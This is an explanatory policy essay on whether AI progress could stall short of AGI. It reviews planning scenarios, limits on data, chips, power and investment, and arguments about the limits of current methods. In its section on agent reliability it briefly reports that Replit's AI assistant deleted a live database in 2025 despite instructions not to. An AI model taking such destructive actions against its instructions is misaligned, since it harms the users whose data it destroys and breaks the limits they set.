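# Whether AI progress will stall short of AGI, and how precautionary policy can allow for it

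## What a stall would mean, and the futures governments plan for

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly for more than a decade. It could keep improving until machines can do most of the work that people now do for pay, or it could stall before then for lack of data, money or ideas. Governments have to settle safety rules, research budgets and plans for schools and power grids before they know which will happen. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call this the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They think progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically.

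Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the term in roughly this sense in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. They admit that this definition doesn't specify which tasks count or how many of them make "most". Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Under their definition, AGI has to match people on all nine of the OECD's capability scales, which include handling objects and moving about as a robot, so a system that automated every office job would still not qualify. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects,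 as AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Progress so far has come mainly from scaling. An AI model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts gradually as the model processes data. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, and the hardware that supplies it. Scaling means using more compute and data in training. Since OpenAI's o1 models of 2024, it has also meant using more compute on each answer, so that the model works through a problem in steps. According to Hobbs and colleagues, developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) have more than quadrupled their training compute every year since 2010.

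Developers kept doing this because the improvements followed a regular pattern. A scaling law is a measured curve that links a model's prediction error to its compute, data and parameters. The curve is usually a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same percentage of the avoidable error, and each further step needs ten times as much compute as the one before. Hobbs and colleagues describe scaling laws as trends in past data, "not immutable rules". The curve could bend, or it could hold while lower error stops bringing useful new abilities.

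A stall is a period of several years in which the best AI systems gain almost no new capabilities. It may be temporary or permanent. A slowdown is milder, with progress continuing but clearly more slowly than in recent years. An AI winter is a collapse in funding and interest after AI fails to meet expectations. It is distinct from a stall or a slowdown, though it could cause a stall or follow from one.

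### The difference between "not soon" and "never"

People who doubt that AGI is coming often conflate three claims. One is that AGI is not near, which is compatible with steady improvement every year until it arrives. Some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted held this kind of view, expecting fairly slow progress to 2030 and systems at about human level in later decades.

Another claim, that progress will pause, is about speed and leaves open how capable AI will be when the pause begins. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off. Progress could also resume after a pause.

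A few years without progress cannot establish that AGI will never come. If the best systems of 2030 are no better than those of 2027, this would show that the methods laboratories tried in those years, with the chips and money they had, went no further. But those three years could look the same whether AGI is fifty years away or impossible, so they would hardly help to tell the two apart. A lack of progress after very heavy spending would still be good evidence against AGI in the early 2030s, and against the methods used at the time.

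Concluding from a stall that AGI will never arrive would require a reason why no method could work. The OECD paper compares a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. Engineers could explain that limit, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Researchers have not agreed on any comparable barrier for AI. Even the sound barrier made faster passenger flight impractical rather than impossible.

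A government that mistakes a pause in AI progress for a permanent stall may give up the staff and powers it would need when progress resumes. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a similar risk in the outlook for its slowest path: slower progress could make a sudden later breakthrough more likely to catch institutions off guard.

### Capability, deployment and social change

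AI can also stall in one respect while it advances in another. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when products and workplaces use the capability widely. Social transformation begins when it has large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

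The gaps between these stages can be long. American manufacturing productivity rose two to four decades after factories adopted electric power. AI may move faster, since companies can distribute software over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that the old delays will recur.

In the OECD's stall scenario, laboratories stop making progress, but businesses go on for years building products from existing AI. Conversely, the Government Office for Science allows that AI might keep improving while restricted access, law and organisations' habits limit its use. Productivity figures are therefore poor evidence of whether capability has stalled. Whether governments should watch capability or economic effects depends on the policy. A model that can find unknown flaws in critical software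 is dangerous as soon as it exists, whereas labour and education policy can follow the economic effects, which leaves more time to observe and adjust.

Capability was still rising fast in December 2026. One common measure is the time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. Using data from the testing organisation METR, the Government Office for Science puts the horizon for software tasks at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, or between seven and eight doublings in 23 months. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Hobbs and colleagues recorded a rise from 2% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. In 2025 AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for students who have not yet entered university, and at the world finals of the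 leading programming contest for university teams. However, computers can often check answers in code and mathematics, which makes both unusually good material for training. The Government Office for Science cautions that the software figures do not imply equal autonomy in other kinds of work.

### Three sets of planning scenarios

Planners who cannot forecast a technology often use scenarios instead, which are detailed accounts of different futures. Officials can test a policy against each scenario to see where it fails.

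Hobbs and colleagues set out four paths to 2030. To make them concrete, they started from the time horizons of 2025, when the horizon for software tasks was doubling about every seven months, and gave each path its own growth rule.

| Path | Rule for the time horizon | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then flat | 4 hours | Speed of airliners after 1960 |
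| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Doublings keep their current pace | 24 days | Moore's law, the regular doubling of chips' computing power |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

Small differences between the rules produce large differences in outcome. If the first doubling takes seven months, eight or nine doublings fit into five years at a constant pace, but fewer than five do if each takes 30% longer than the one before. If each takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings would occur within 70 months, so that rule can describe only a few years of acceleration.

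The OECD team built the scenarios by reviewing the research literature, interviewing nine experts in computer science and robotics, extrapolating trends and using standard foresight techniques such as horizon scanning. An OECD expert group then reviewed the result. The team assigns no probabilities to the scenarios and says they are not predictions. The paper does not represent the OECD's official views. The consulted experts mostly expected progress in the range of the "slows" and "continues" paths, with low confidence, and some of them found a halt plausible. The paper also gives reasons to doubt its stall scenario. Judging by past progress, five years should bring at least some useful new algorithms, and even disappointing returns from scaling should add up to some improvement.

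The evidence behind the OECD paper ends in October 2025, so its stall scenario is already out of date. The scenario's ceiling for software tasks is four hours, and METR's figure for February 2026 is three times that. A stall that began now would leave the world with much more capable systems than the scenario describes, so a government that uses it should keep the general outline but update the numbers.

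The British scenarios, from June 2026, cover more than technology. The Government Office for Science built them from six "critical uncertainties", each scored from 1 to 5: capability, distribution and access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. The method dates from a 2023 round that drew on more than 70 experts. That round had five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, giving 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For 2026 the office made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, gathered new evidence and rewrote all the scenarios.

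The five scenarios follow three trajectories. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates in Take-Off. Scenarios that share a trajectory differ in other ways. Slow Burn has good security and little adoption, for example, while in Open Frontier freely available models and their misuse are widespread. The office leaves out any response by the UK government so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. It gives no likelihoods, and it too says that the scenarios are not predictions.

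None of the five futures is a true stall. Even the lowest capability score represents systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, with progress slowing only after 2028.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, does include a plateau. Its five scenarios, Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, differ mainly in how fast AI advances and how few actors control its development. The Centre began with 25 factors and cut them to nine, each of which either happens or does not, giving 512 combinations. Its staff discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with 20 outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry. The staff considered attaching likelihoods but decided against it.

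The Centre for Future Generations discarded any combination in which the United States and China escalate their race but AI has not greatly sped up AI research, because it expected that governments would not treat AI as a security priority without that speed-up. This matters for anyone planning for a stall, since it excludes a future in which progress stops but the rivalry continues.

The Plateau scenario rests on four assumptions: bigger models bring sharply diminishing returns, AI agents remain unreliable on long tasks, adoption is gradual, and investors lose patience. *The future of AI*, the online version of the Centre for Future Generations' study, gives the scenario two endings. Both begin in 2027, when the leading company bets on a training run five times larger than any previous public one. In one, the run disappoints, investment collapses and capability stays roughly flat. In the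 other, it works and rapid progress resumes, so the plateau turns out to have lasted a year or two. Nobody in the story could have told in early 2027 which ending was coming. The dates have not held up, since the story has progress levelling off by late 2026. But *The future of AI* never offered the scenario as a forecast, so this is a reason to change the dates rather than drop the plateau.

Agreement among the three sets counts for less than it seems, because they share people and methods. Hobbs and Docherty, who worked on the OECD paper, also contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. The Centre treated the earlier British exercise, which also combined factors, as support for its choice of method. The UK's AI Security Institute helped produce the British set, and one of its staff was among the nine experts the OECD team interviewed. The sets differ on how far progress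 could slow. The OECD and the Centre each describe a future in which frontier AI stops advancing, but the British government does not, so a British department that tests its plans only against the official scenarios will not have tested them against a stall.

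## How data, computing power and money could run short

AI developers have increased the compute and data used to train their best models several-fold every year. If they can't keep doing so, progress from scaling will slow, even if the scaling laws still hold.

### Why progress depends on growing inputs

As a formula, the scaling law usually takes this form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L is a model's prediction error and C is its training compute. L∞ is the part of the error that more compute can't remove, for instance because some text is unpredictable. The other term is the reducible error. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. To halve the reducible error, a developer has to multiply compute by 2^(1/α).

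If the exponent is 0.05, for example, halving the reducible error takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute. Real exponents vary with the model and the data. That increase would take about 9 years if compute grew 4.5-fold a year, and about 53 years if it grew 1.3-fold a year.

Compute in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Growth of 4.5-fold a year therefore roughly matches the recent trend, while 1.3-fold is the growth that remains when a developer's budget stops growing and only the chips improve.

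Lower error is also worth paying for only if it makes a model more useful. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though, as Bengio and colleagues point out, its technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws. Forecasts that count only compute can also miss gains from cleverer ways of using existing models. An older estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made the costs of progress look steep. A billion-dollar version of a model would apparently have passed only about 80% of one set of tests, and a trillion-dollar version 90%. But the record was already above both figures because of such gains.

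### High-quality text

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). The compute required is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Developers usually raise both together, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about ten times as much text, and the supply of human writing grows far more slowly than that.

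Epoch AI has projected that developers could exhaust the stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cites that range and adds that some leading researchers think the good text has already run out. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. Yet the Stanford survey reports that leading models already train on tens of trillions of tokens, so either the estimate is too low or developers are also using repeated, private or lower-quality text. New text is also increasingly written by AI, which by one estimate in the same survey has generated more than half of new online content since January 2025.

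The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its 2026 panel, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, concluded in November that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel expects further gains to come mostly from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer. The panel did not predict a stall, and according to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), it expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace lasts.

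Developers have several substitutes for fresh text. Video could supply 100 to 1,000 times as many tokens as high-quality web text, though Bengio and colleagues note that a single frame carries less meaning than a paragraph. Better data selection also helps. Stanford HAI's example is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model whose developers removed duplicates and chose their data carefully. It has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, yet Stanford HAI calls the two models' results comparable on several benchmarks. That overstates the similarity on at least one of them. On AIME 2025, a mathematics exam for high-school students, Olmo 3 scored about 78% and Grok 4 about 93%, according to Stanford HAI's chart.

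Another substitute is synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Early experiments showed that models can deteriorate badly when synthetic data replaces real data in their training. Later work avoided this by keeping some real data. Stanford HAI reports that mixing the two can speed up pre-training by a factor of five to ten at scale, but that the finished model is no better than one trained on real data alone. Purely synthetic training has worked for small models and narrow tasks. There is still no definitive evidence that synthetic data can make up for a shortage of human text in pre-training.

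Model-generated data works better after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The model produces its own data, so the supply depends on compute and on the number of problems a program can check. Developers have trained recent reasoning models largely in this way. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think that data from a model's own interactions with simulations and the real world may overcome the text shortage "relatively smoothly".

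Text will thus probably run short first, but developers have also made the most progress in working around this limit, at least where a machine can check the answer. Machines have no such way to check strategic plans or new scientific hypotheses, and errors in these areas can build up as models learn from one another's output. Bengio and colleagues describe one possible remedy, separate models that learn to judge answers, as largely theoretical.

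### Chips and memory

Researchers measure AI computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a chip that Nvidia sells for data centres. According to Stanford HAI's figures, world capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022 and reached about 17 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Supply has grown more slowly in recent years, with the new capacity sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to the running estimates in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

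The leading laboratories have increased their computing power faster than the world's total AI compute has grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their combined share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

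This change could come within a few years. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures show Anthropic's spending on compute growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar date. It puts the growth in raw compute for frontier training systems at about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year.

Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic about chips. On the estimates they cite, manufacturers could support a training run in 2030 with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Continuing the current trend would require only 10,000 times. This is compatible with Epoch AI's view, because the estimates cover what the industry could produce if somebody paid for it, and Epoch AI is concerned that few buyers could. Once the laboratories can no longer take a larger share of AI chips and data centres, fourfold annual growth would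 require total spending on them to more than double every year. That spending may be about $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling every year would take it to $8 trillion by 2030, which is close to 8% of present world output.

The supply of AI chips is also fragile. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, though it has begun production in the United States. A war or an earthquake could interrupt production in any year, regardless of the trend in supply, and a new chip factory takes three to five years to build. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Stanford HAI names only three leading makers of this memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Bengio and colleagues mention shortages of chip components as a cause of delay but don't separately estimate when memory might run short.

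Laboratories also use chips to serve customers, which leaves fewer for training. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen by about 30% that year. A laboratory with more paying customers has more money for compute, but it must also use more compute to serve them.

Longer training runs are another source of growth that is close to its limit. Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, since better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. On current trends, frontier models will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing replaced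 it, growth in training compute would slow from 4.5-fold to about 3.2-fold a year. Developers can compensate by training on more chips at once, which adds to the demand for power.

### Electricity, building times and local opposition

At the end of 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts (GW), about what New York state needs at its peak. On current trends the largest single training run of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW. Bengio and colleagues judge that the power plants and grid connections now planned in the United States can probably support runs of around 10 GW spread across several regions. They conclude that energy will probably not stop the growth of compute before 2030. That conclusion is safe for the lower half of the range, but a 16 GW run would need more power than they expect the planned plants and connections to supply.

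Leading chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago, but the computation used in training runs has grown faster, so they need more power. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, and the company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts.

Larger data centres take longer to build, which slows growth in computing capacity even when money is available. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of data centres has ten times the capacity of the one before. If a generation takes one year from decision to use, capacity grows tenfold a year. If it takes two years, capacity grows 3.2-fold a year, and if it takes three, just over twofold. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* combines this effect with investors' caution. When costs reach hundreds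 of billions of dollars, investors will prefer to see what one step's product earns before funding the next, and longer projects lengthen each of these rounds. Epoch AI expected a slowdown "soon", but the construction record showed none by June 2026. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Public opposition may lengthen building times further. Constantin reports that US voters went against AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, and the AI100 panel also noted a growing backlash. We can't tell from the number of votes how much capacity they block, and a company that loses in one county can build in another, or abroad. This makes the timing of this limit the hardest to estimate. For now, opposition is better evidence of delay and higher costs than of a cap on total capacity. It would matter more if restrictions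 spread from towns to whole states, or if the places still willing to host data centres had no spare power.

### Investors' patience

Most of these limits raise developers' costs before they become absolute. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million, and project $1–10 billion for the next generation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, while Epoch AI estimates 1.3 times. Even at the higher rate, a developer who wants 4.5 times as much compute each year must spend three times as much. Starting from $1 billion, the cost of a training run would reach $3 billion after one year, $27 billion after three and $243 billion after five. That last figure is about a quarter of what the world now spends on AI infrastructure in a year.

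Total spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. This spending takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the construction. Further increases therefore depend more on borrowing or new income, and money could run short before chips or electricity do. Epoch AI says that rapid growth in this spending is not guaranteed to continue beyond 2026.

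The AI100 panel found that AI's economic impact does not yet show up in macroeconomic statistics or in companies' returns, and wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way". Nvidia accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025, and Smith lists fears of a financial bubble among the panel's main points.

However, the leading laboratories' sales are growing very fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. In the third quarter its spending on compute and infrastructure ran at close to $40 billion a year. Its sales are thus on the scale of its compute bill, but the industry as a whole has spent far more and has yet to earn its money back. Some of the value also goes to users who pay little or nothing, which benefits society but does not help companies repay their loans. Stanford HAI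 estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers, beyond what they paid for it.

### How far better methods can make up the difference

Developers can also get more out of the compute they have. Gains in algorithmic efficiency are measured by how much less compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. For language models, Bengio and colleagues give a central estimate of threefold a year, with a range of two- to sixfold. Genewein and colleagues cite a similar threefold rate for image recognition since 2012 and a newer estimate of about sixfold across many benchmarks. Most of the gains come from many small improvements, and relatively little comes from rare breakthroughs.

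Multiplying these gains by the growth in physical compute gives what researchers call effective compute. The table shows how long it would take to halve the reducible error when effective compute is used in the earlier illustration, with an exponent of 0.05.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | If compute grows 4.5-fold a year | If compute grows 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 years | 53 years |
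| 2-fold | 6 years | 15 years |
| 3-fold | 5 years | 10 years |
| 6-fold | 4 years | 7 years |

If budgets stopped growing but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, progress would slow by half, which is far from a stall. If algorithms also stopped improving, progress would be about ten times slower than it is with both budget growth and better algorithms. Much therefore depends on whether algorithms can keep improving without rapid growth in compute.

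Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that better algorithms cannot make up for slower growth in compute. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so in their model algorithmic progress also depends on spending on compute. Because AI's time horizon and its compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, they find that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. At face value, a fall in compute growth from 4.5-fold to 1.3-fold a year would stretch the time horizon's recent doubling time from seven months to about 40 months, which would be close to a stall.

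The argument has weak points. Compute and algorithms improved together throughout those years, so the historical record cannot show how either would have progressed alone. Whitfill and colleagues also describe their experimental support as limited, and their model assumes that AI systems cannot improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Still, it is plausible that algorithmic progress depends on compute, because a laboratory that cannot afford large experiments will find it harder to learn which ideas work at large scale.

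The other main offset is using more compute per answer, which lets a model solve problems it cannot solve in a single pass. Genewein and colleagues point to very costly runs in 2026 that produced results such as a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. This method needs no new human text. But unlike training, which the developer pays for once, long reasoning costs money for every answer, and it increases the need for chips just as customer demand is rising.

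Efficiency is improving here too. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying compute grew only 2.6-fold. Genewein and colleagues cite one study in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and another in which it fell by a factor of 13, though competition between sellers explains part of the drop. They assume, more cautiously, that the cost of computation falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This would spread existing abilities widely even if the most advanced systems stopped improving, and it would let laboratories on fixed budgets try things they cannot afford now.

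### How a financial correction could cause a stall

A shortage of money could stop progress even if AI development reached no physical limit. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, which buy the chips largely out of their own profits. If AI products earned less than investors expected, or credit became expensive for unrelated reasons, the laboratories would raise less money and rent less computing power, and the cloud companies would then order fewer chips. Bengio and colleagues think such a cut could limit progress, and they say uncertainty about future investment is a major reason capabilities in the coming years are hard to predict.

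The size of a spending cut makes a large difference to how fast AI compute grows. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year, chips improve by 30% a year and no chips wear out. If spending then stays flat, the stock still grows 1.8-fold in the next year and 1.6-fold in the year after, and growth gradually approaches 1.3-fold. This is why Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a sudden "wall" if spending levels off. If spending halves instead, growth drops to 1.4-fold in the first year.

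After a drop like that, most further progress would have to come from better algorithms, while laboratories were losing staff and cutting back experiments. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that algorithmic progress depends on compute, the best models might improve very little for several years. Otherwise, small teams could keep making gains on the chips already installed. A crash would also make computing power cheap for anyone who still had cash, including governments and companies with profitable businesses outside AI.

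Progress would take time to resume after confidence returned, because the chip factories, power stations and data centres that nobody started building during the downturn would be missing three to five years later. The scaling laws could hold throughout, but frontier models would have stopped improving because nobody was paying for larger ones. To outsiders, this would look much the same as a technical limit.

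## Whether present methods can reach general intelligence

More money, chips and data would not be enough if AGI requires some ability that today's methods cannot produce. Sceptics who argue this mostly accept that language models will keep improving at what they already do well. They object that training improves what it measures, namely how well a model predicts text and, more recently, how many problems with checkable answers it solves. Many jobs also depend on abilities that neither measure captures, and a larger model may be no better at those.

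### Learning on the job

People get better at a job by doing it, but a language model's parameters stop changing when training ends. After that, the model can use a correction only while the correction remains in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Developers partly get round this by letting models write notes for later use, but much of what an experienced editor or nurse knows is hard to write down. Scaling might not help, because a larger model with fixed parameters would start out knowing more but still learn little from doing the job.

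The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made this objection for a year and a half, though he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that current models are less productive because they lack these learning abilities, and that they remain worse than people at almost everything. OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions worth $1 million each, "but it can't be my video editor". This is one heavy user's judgement, but Patel suggests measuring the gap by timing how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. People do this far faster than current AI.

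Commercial reasons may partly explain why models don't keep learning after release. Reinforcement learning already lets a model learn from its own attempts, and a developer could continue it after release, separately for each customer. But the developer would then have to maintain thousands of different models and redo the work whenever a better base model appeared. The technical problems are harder. Retraining can take hundreds of examples to teach what a person learns from three, and new lessons can overwrite old skills. More compute could make the retraining feasible, but somebody would still have to supply the examples.

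### Reliability over long and messy work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AGI, expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, without becoming a highly autonomous superintelligence. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), and their later work on reliability provides some of the best evidence for it.

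Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time. If errors occur at a constant rate, the tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time are about 69 times shorter than its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. An agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of only about 10 minutes at 99%.

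*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks. It scored consistency (whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task), robustness (whether it copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools) and predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results). Accuracy rose clearly over the two years, but the average of the three scores barely improved. The paper scored safety separately, because averages can hide rare disasters. One of its examples is the software company Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a live database in 2025 despite instructions not to.

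Part of the consistency score follows the formula (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore drops from 1 to 0 on this measure, although it has become more useful. This may explain some of the flat trend, but it would not explain poor robustness or misplaced confidence.

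METR's time horizons support a more hopeful reading. Under the constant-error assumption, doubling the horizon means halving the error rate, and recent doublings have taken about four months. Five or six more would extend the horizon at 99% reliability from 10 minutes to a full working day. But that result would hold only for tasks like METR's, most of which are self-contained and have a clear definition of success.

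Ordinary work is messier, because suppliers miss deliveries, customers change their minds and nobody announces when the task is finished. Rob Wiblin (2026), a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, counts the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts he found to measure it are odd experiments in which AI managers run simulated vending machines, a real café and a real shop, including staff and government paperwork. Models still struggle with such work. A handful of small businesses is enough to show that the gap exists, but too few to show how fast it is closing.

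### Unfamiliar problems

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize, distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. On this view, a model can pass thousands of tests because its training covered similar questions, and still fail when a situation calls for something new. More training data would widen the range of familiar questions without making the model better at handling unfamiliar ones. Chollet concluded that the industry's focus on language models had done harm. In mid-2024, before the first reasoning models came out, he said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

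Chollet's own test soon produced evidence against his view. It consists of coloured-grid puzzles, each with a different rule that the solver must infer from a few examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5%. In December 2024 an early version of the company's o3 reasoning model scored 87.5%, costing thousands of dollars per puzzle. Chollet accepted this as a genuine breakthrough but denied that o3 was AGI, and the ARC Prize has since published harder tests. So the kind of model Chollet criticised learned to handle some unfamiliar rules once developers had trained it to reason and let it use far more compute per answer.

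Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), makes a related argument about the physical world. He argues that text describes objects and movement only sparsely, so a system that learns mainly from text may never learn to predict what happens when it pushes a glass. Ege Erdil, a researcher, does not expect this to hold AI back for long. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is as late as 2040, but that Erdil expects AI to beat any game on the Steam store and fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. If AI can do neither by then, Chollet's and LeCun's case will be considerably stronger.

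### Work that a computer cannot check

Reinforcement learning depends on answers that a program can check. No program can check whether a research direction is promising or a company reorganisation is wise, and the people who could judge may have to wait years for the outcome. More compute allows more attempts, but a model learns little from attempts that cannot be scored reliably.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 tests of public models on both kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results from an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Performance on checkable tasks was still improving exponentially, but when METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs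 useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

METR's results are good evidence that the gap exists, especially since METR also documents how fast AI is improving. They are weaker evidence about whether the gap will last, because METR would need to repeat the tasks on later models to see a trend. There is also some sign that skills carry over between fields. Patel points out that developers first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple coding problems, and that people now find them useful in many other fields. The habits that a checkable reward strengthens, such as trying another approach or looking for an error, are useful in law and medicine too, but METR's results suggest that they don't yet add up to good judgement.

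### The 2025 survey and earlier claims of a wall

Most AI researchers once shared these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 AI researchers for a report published in March 2025. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) reports that 76% of them thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

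The figure reflects what researchers believed before AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and before any AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Some respondents would presumably answer differently today. The question was also narrower than people who quote it often assume, because it did not ask when AGI would arrive. A researcher could expect AGI by 2030 and still answer "very unlikely" if they thought somebody would find a better method first. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models were only a few months old when the survey came out, and a respondent could have seen them as either more scaling or something new.

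Earlier predictions that progress would stall have a poor record. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", an essay. ChatGPT appeared that November, and the much stronger GPT-4 the following March. In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the next large models from OpenAI and its rivals were improving less than their developers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. OpenAI announced o3 about a month later, and progress in mathematics and programming sped up.

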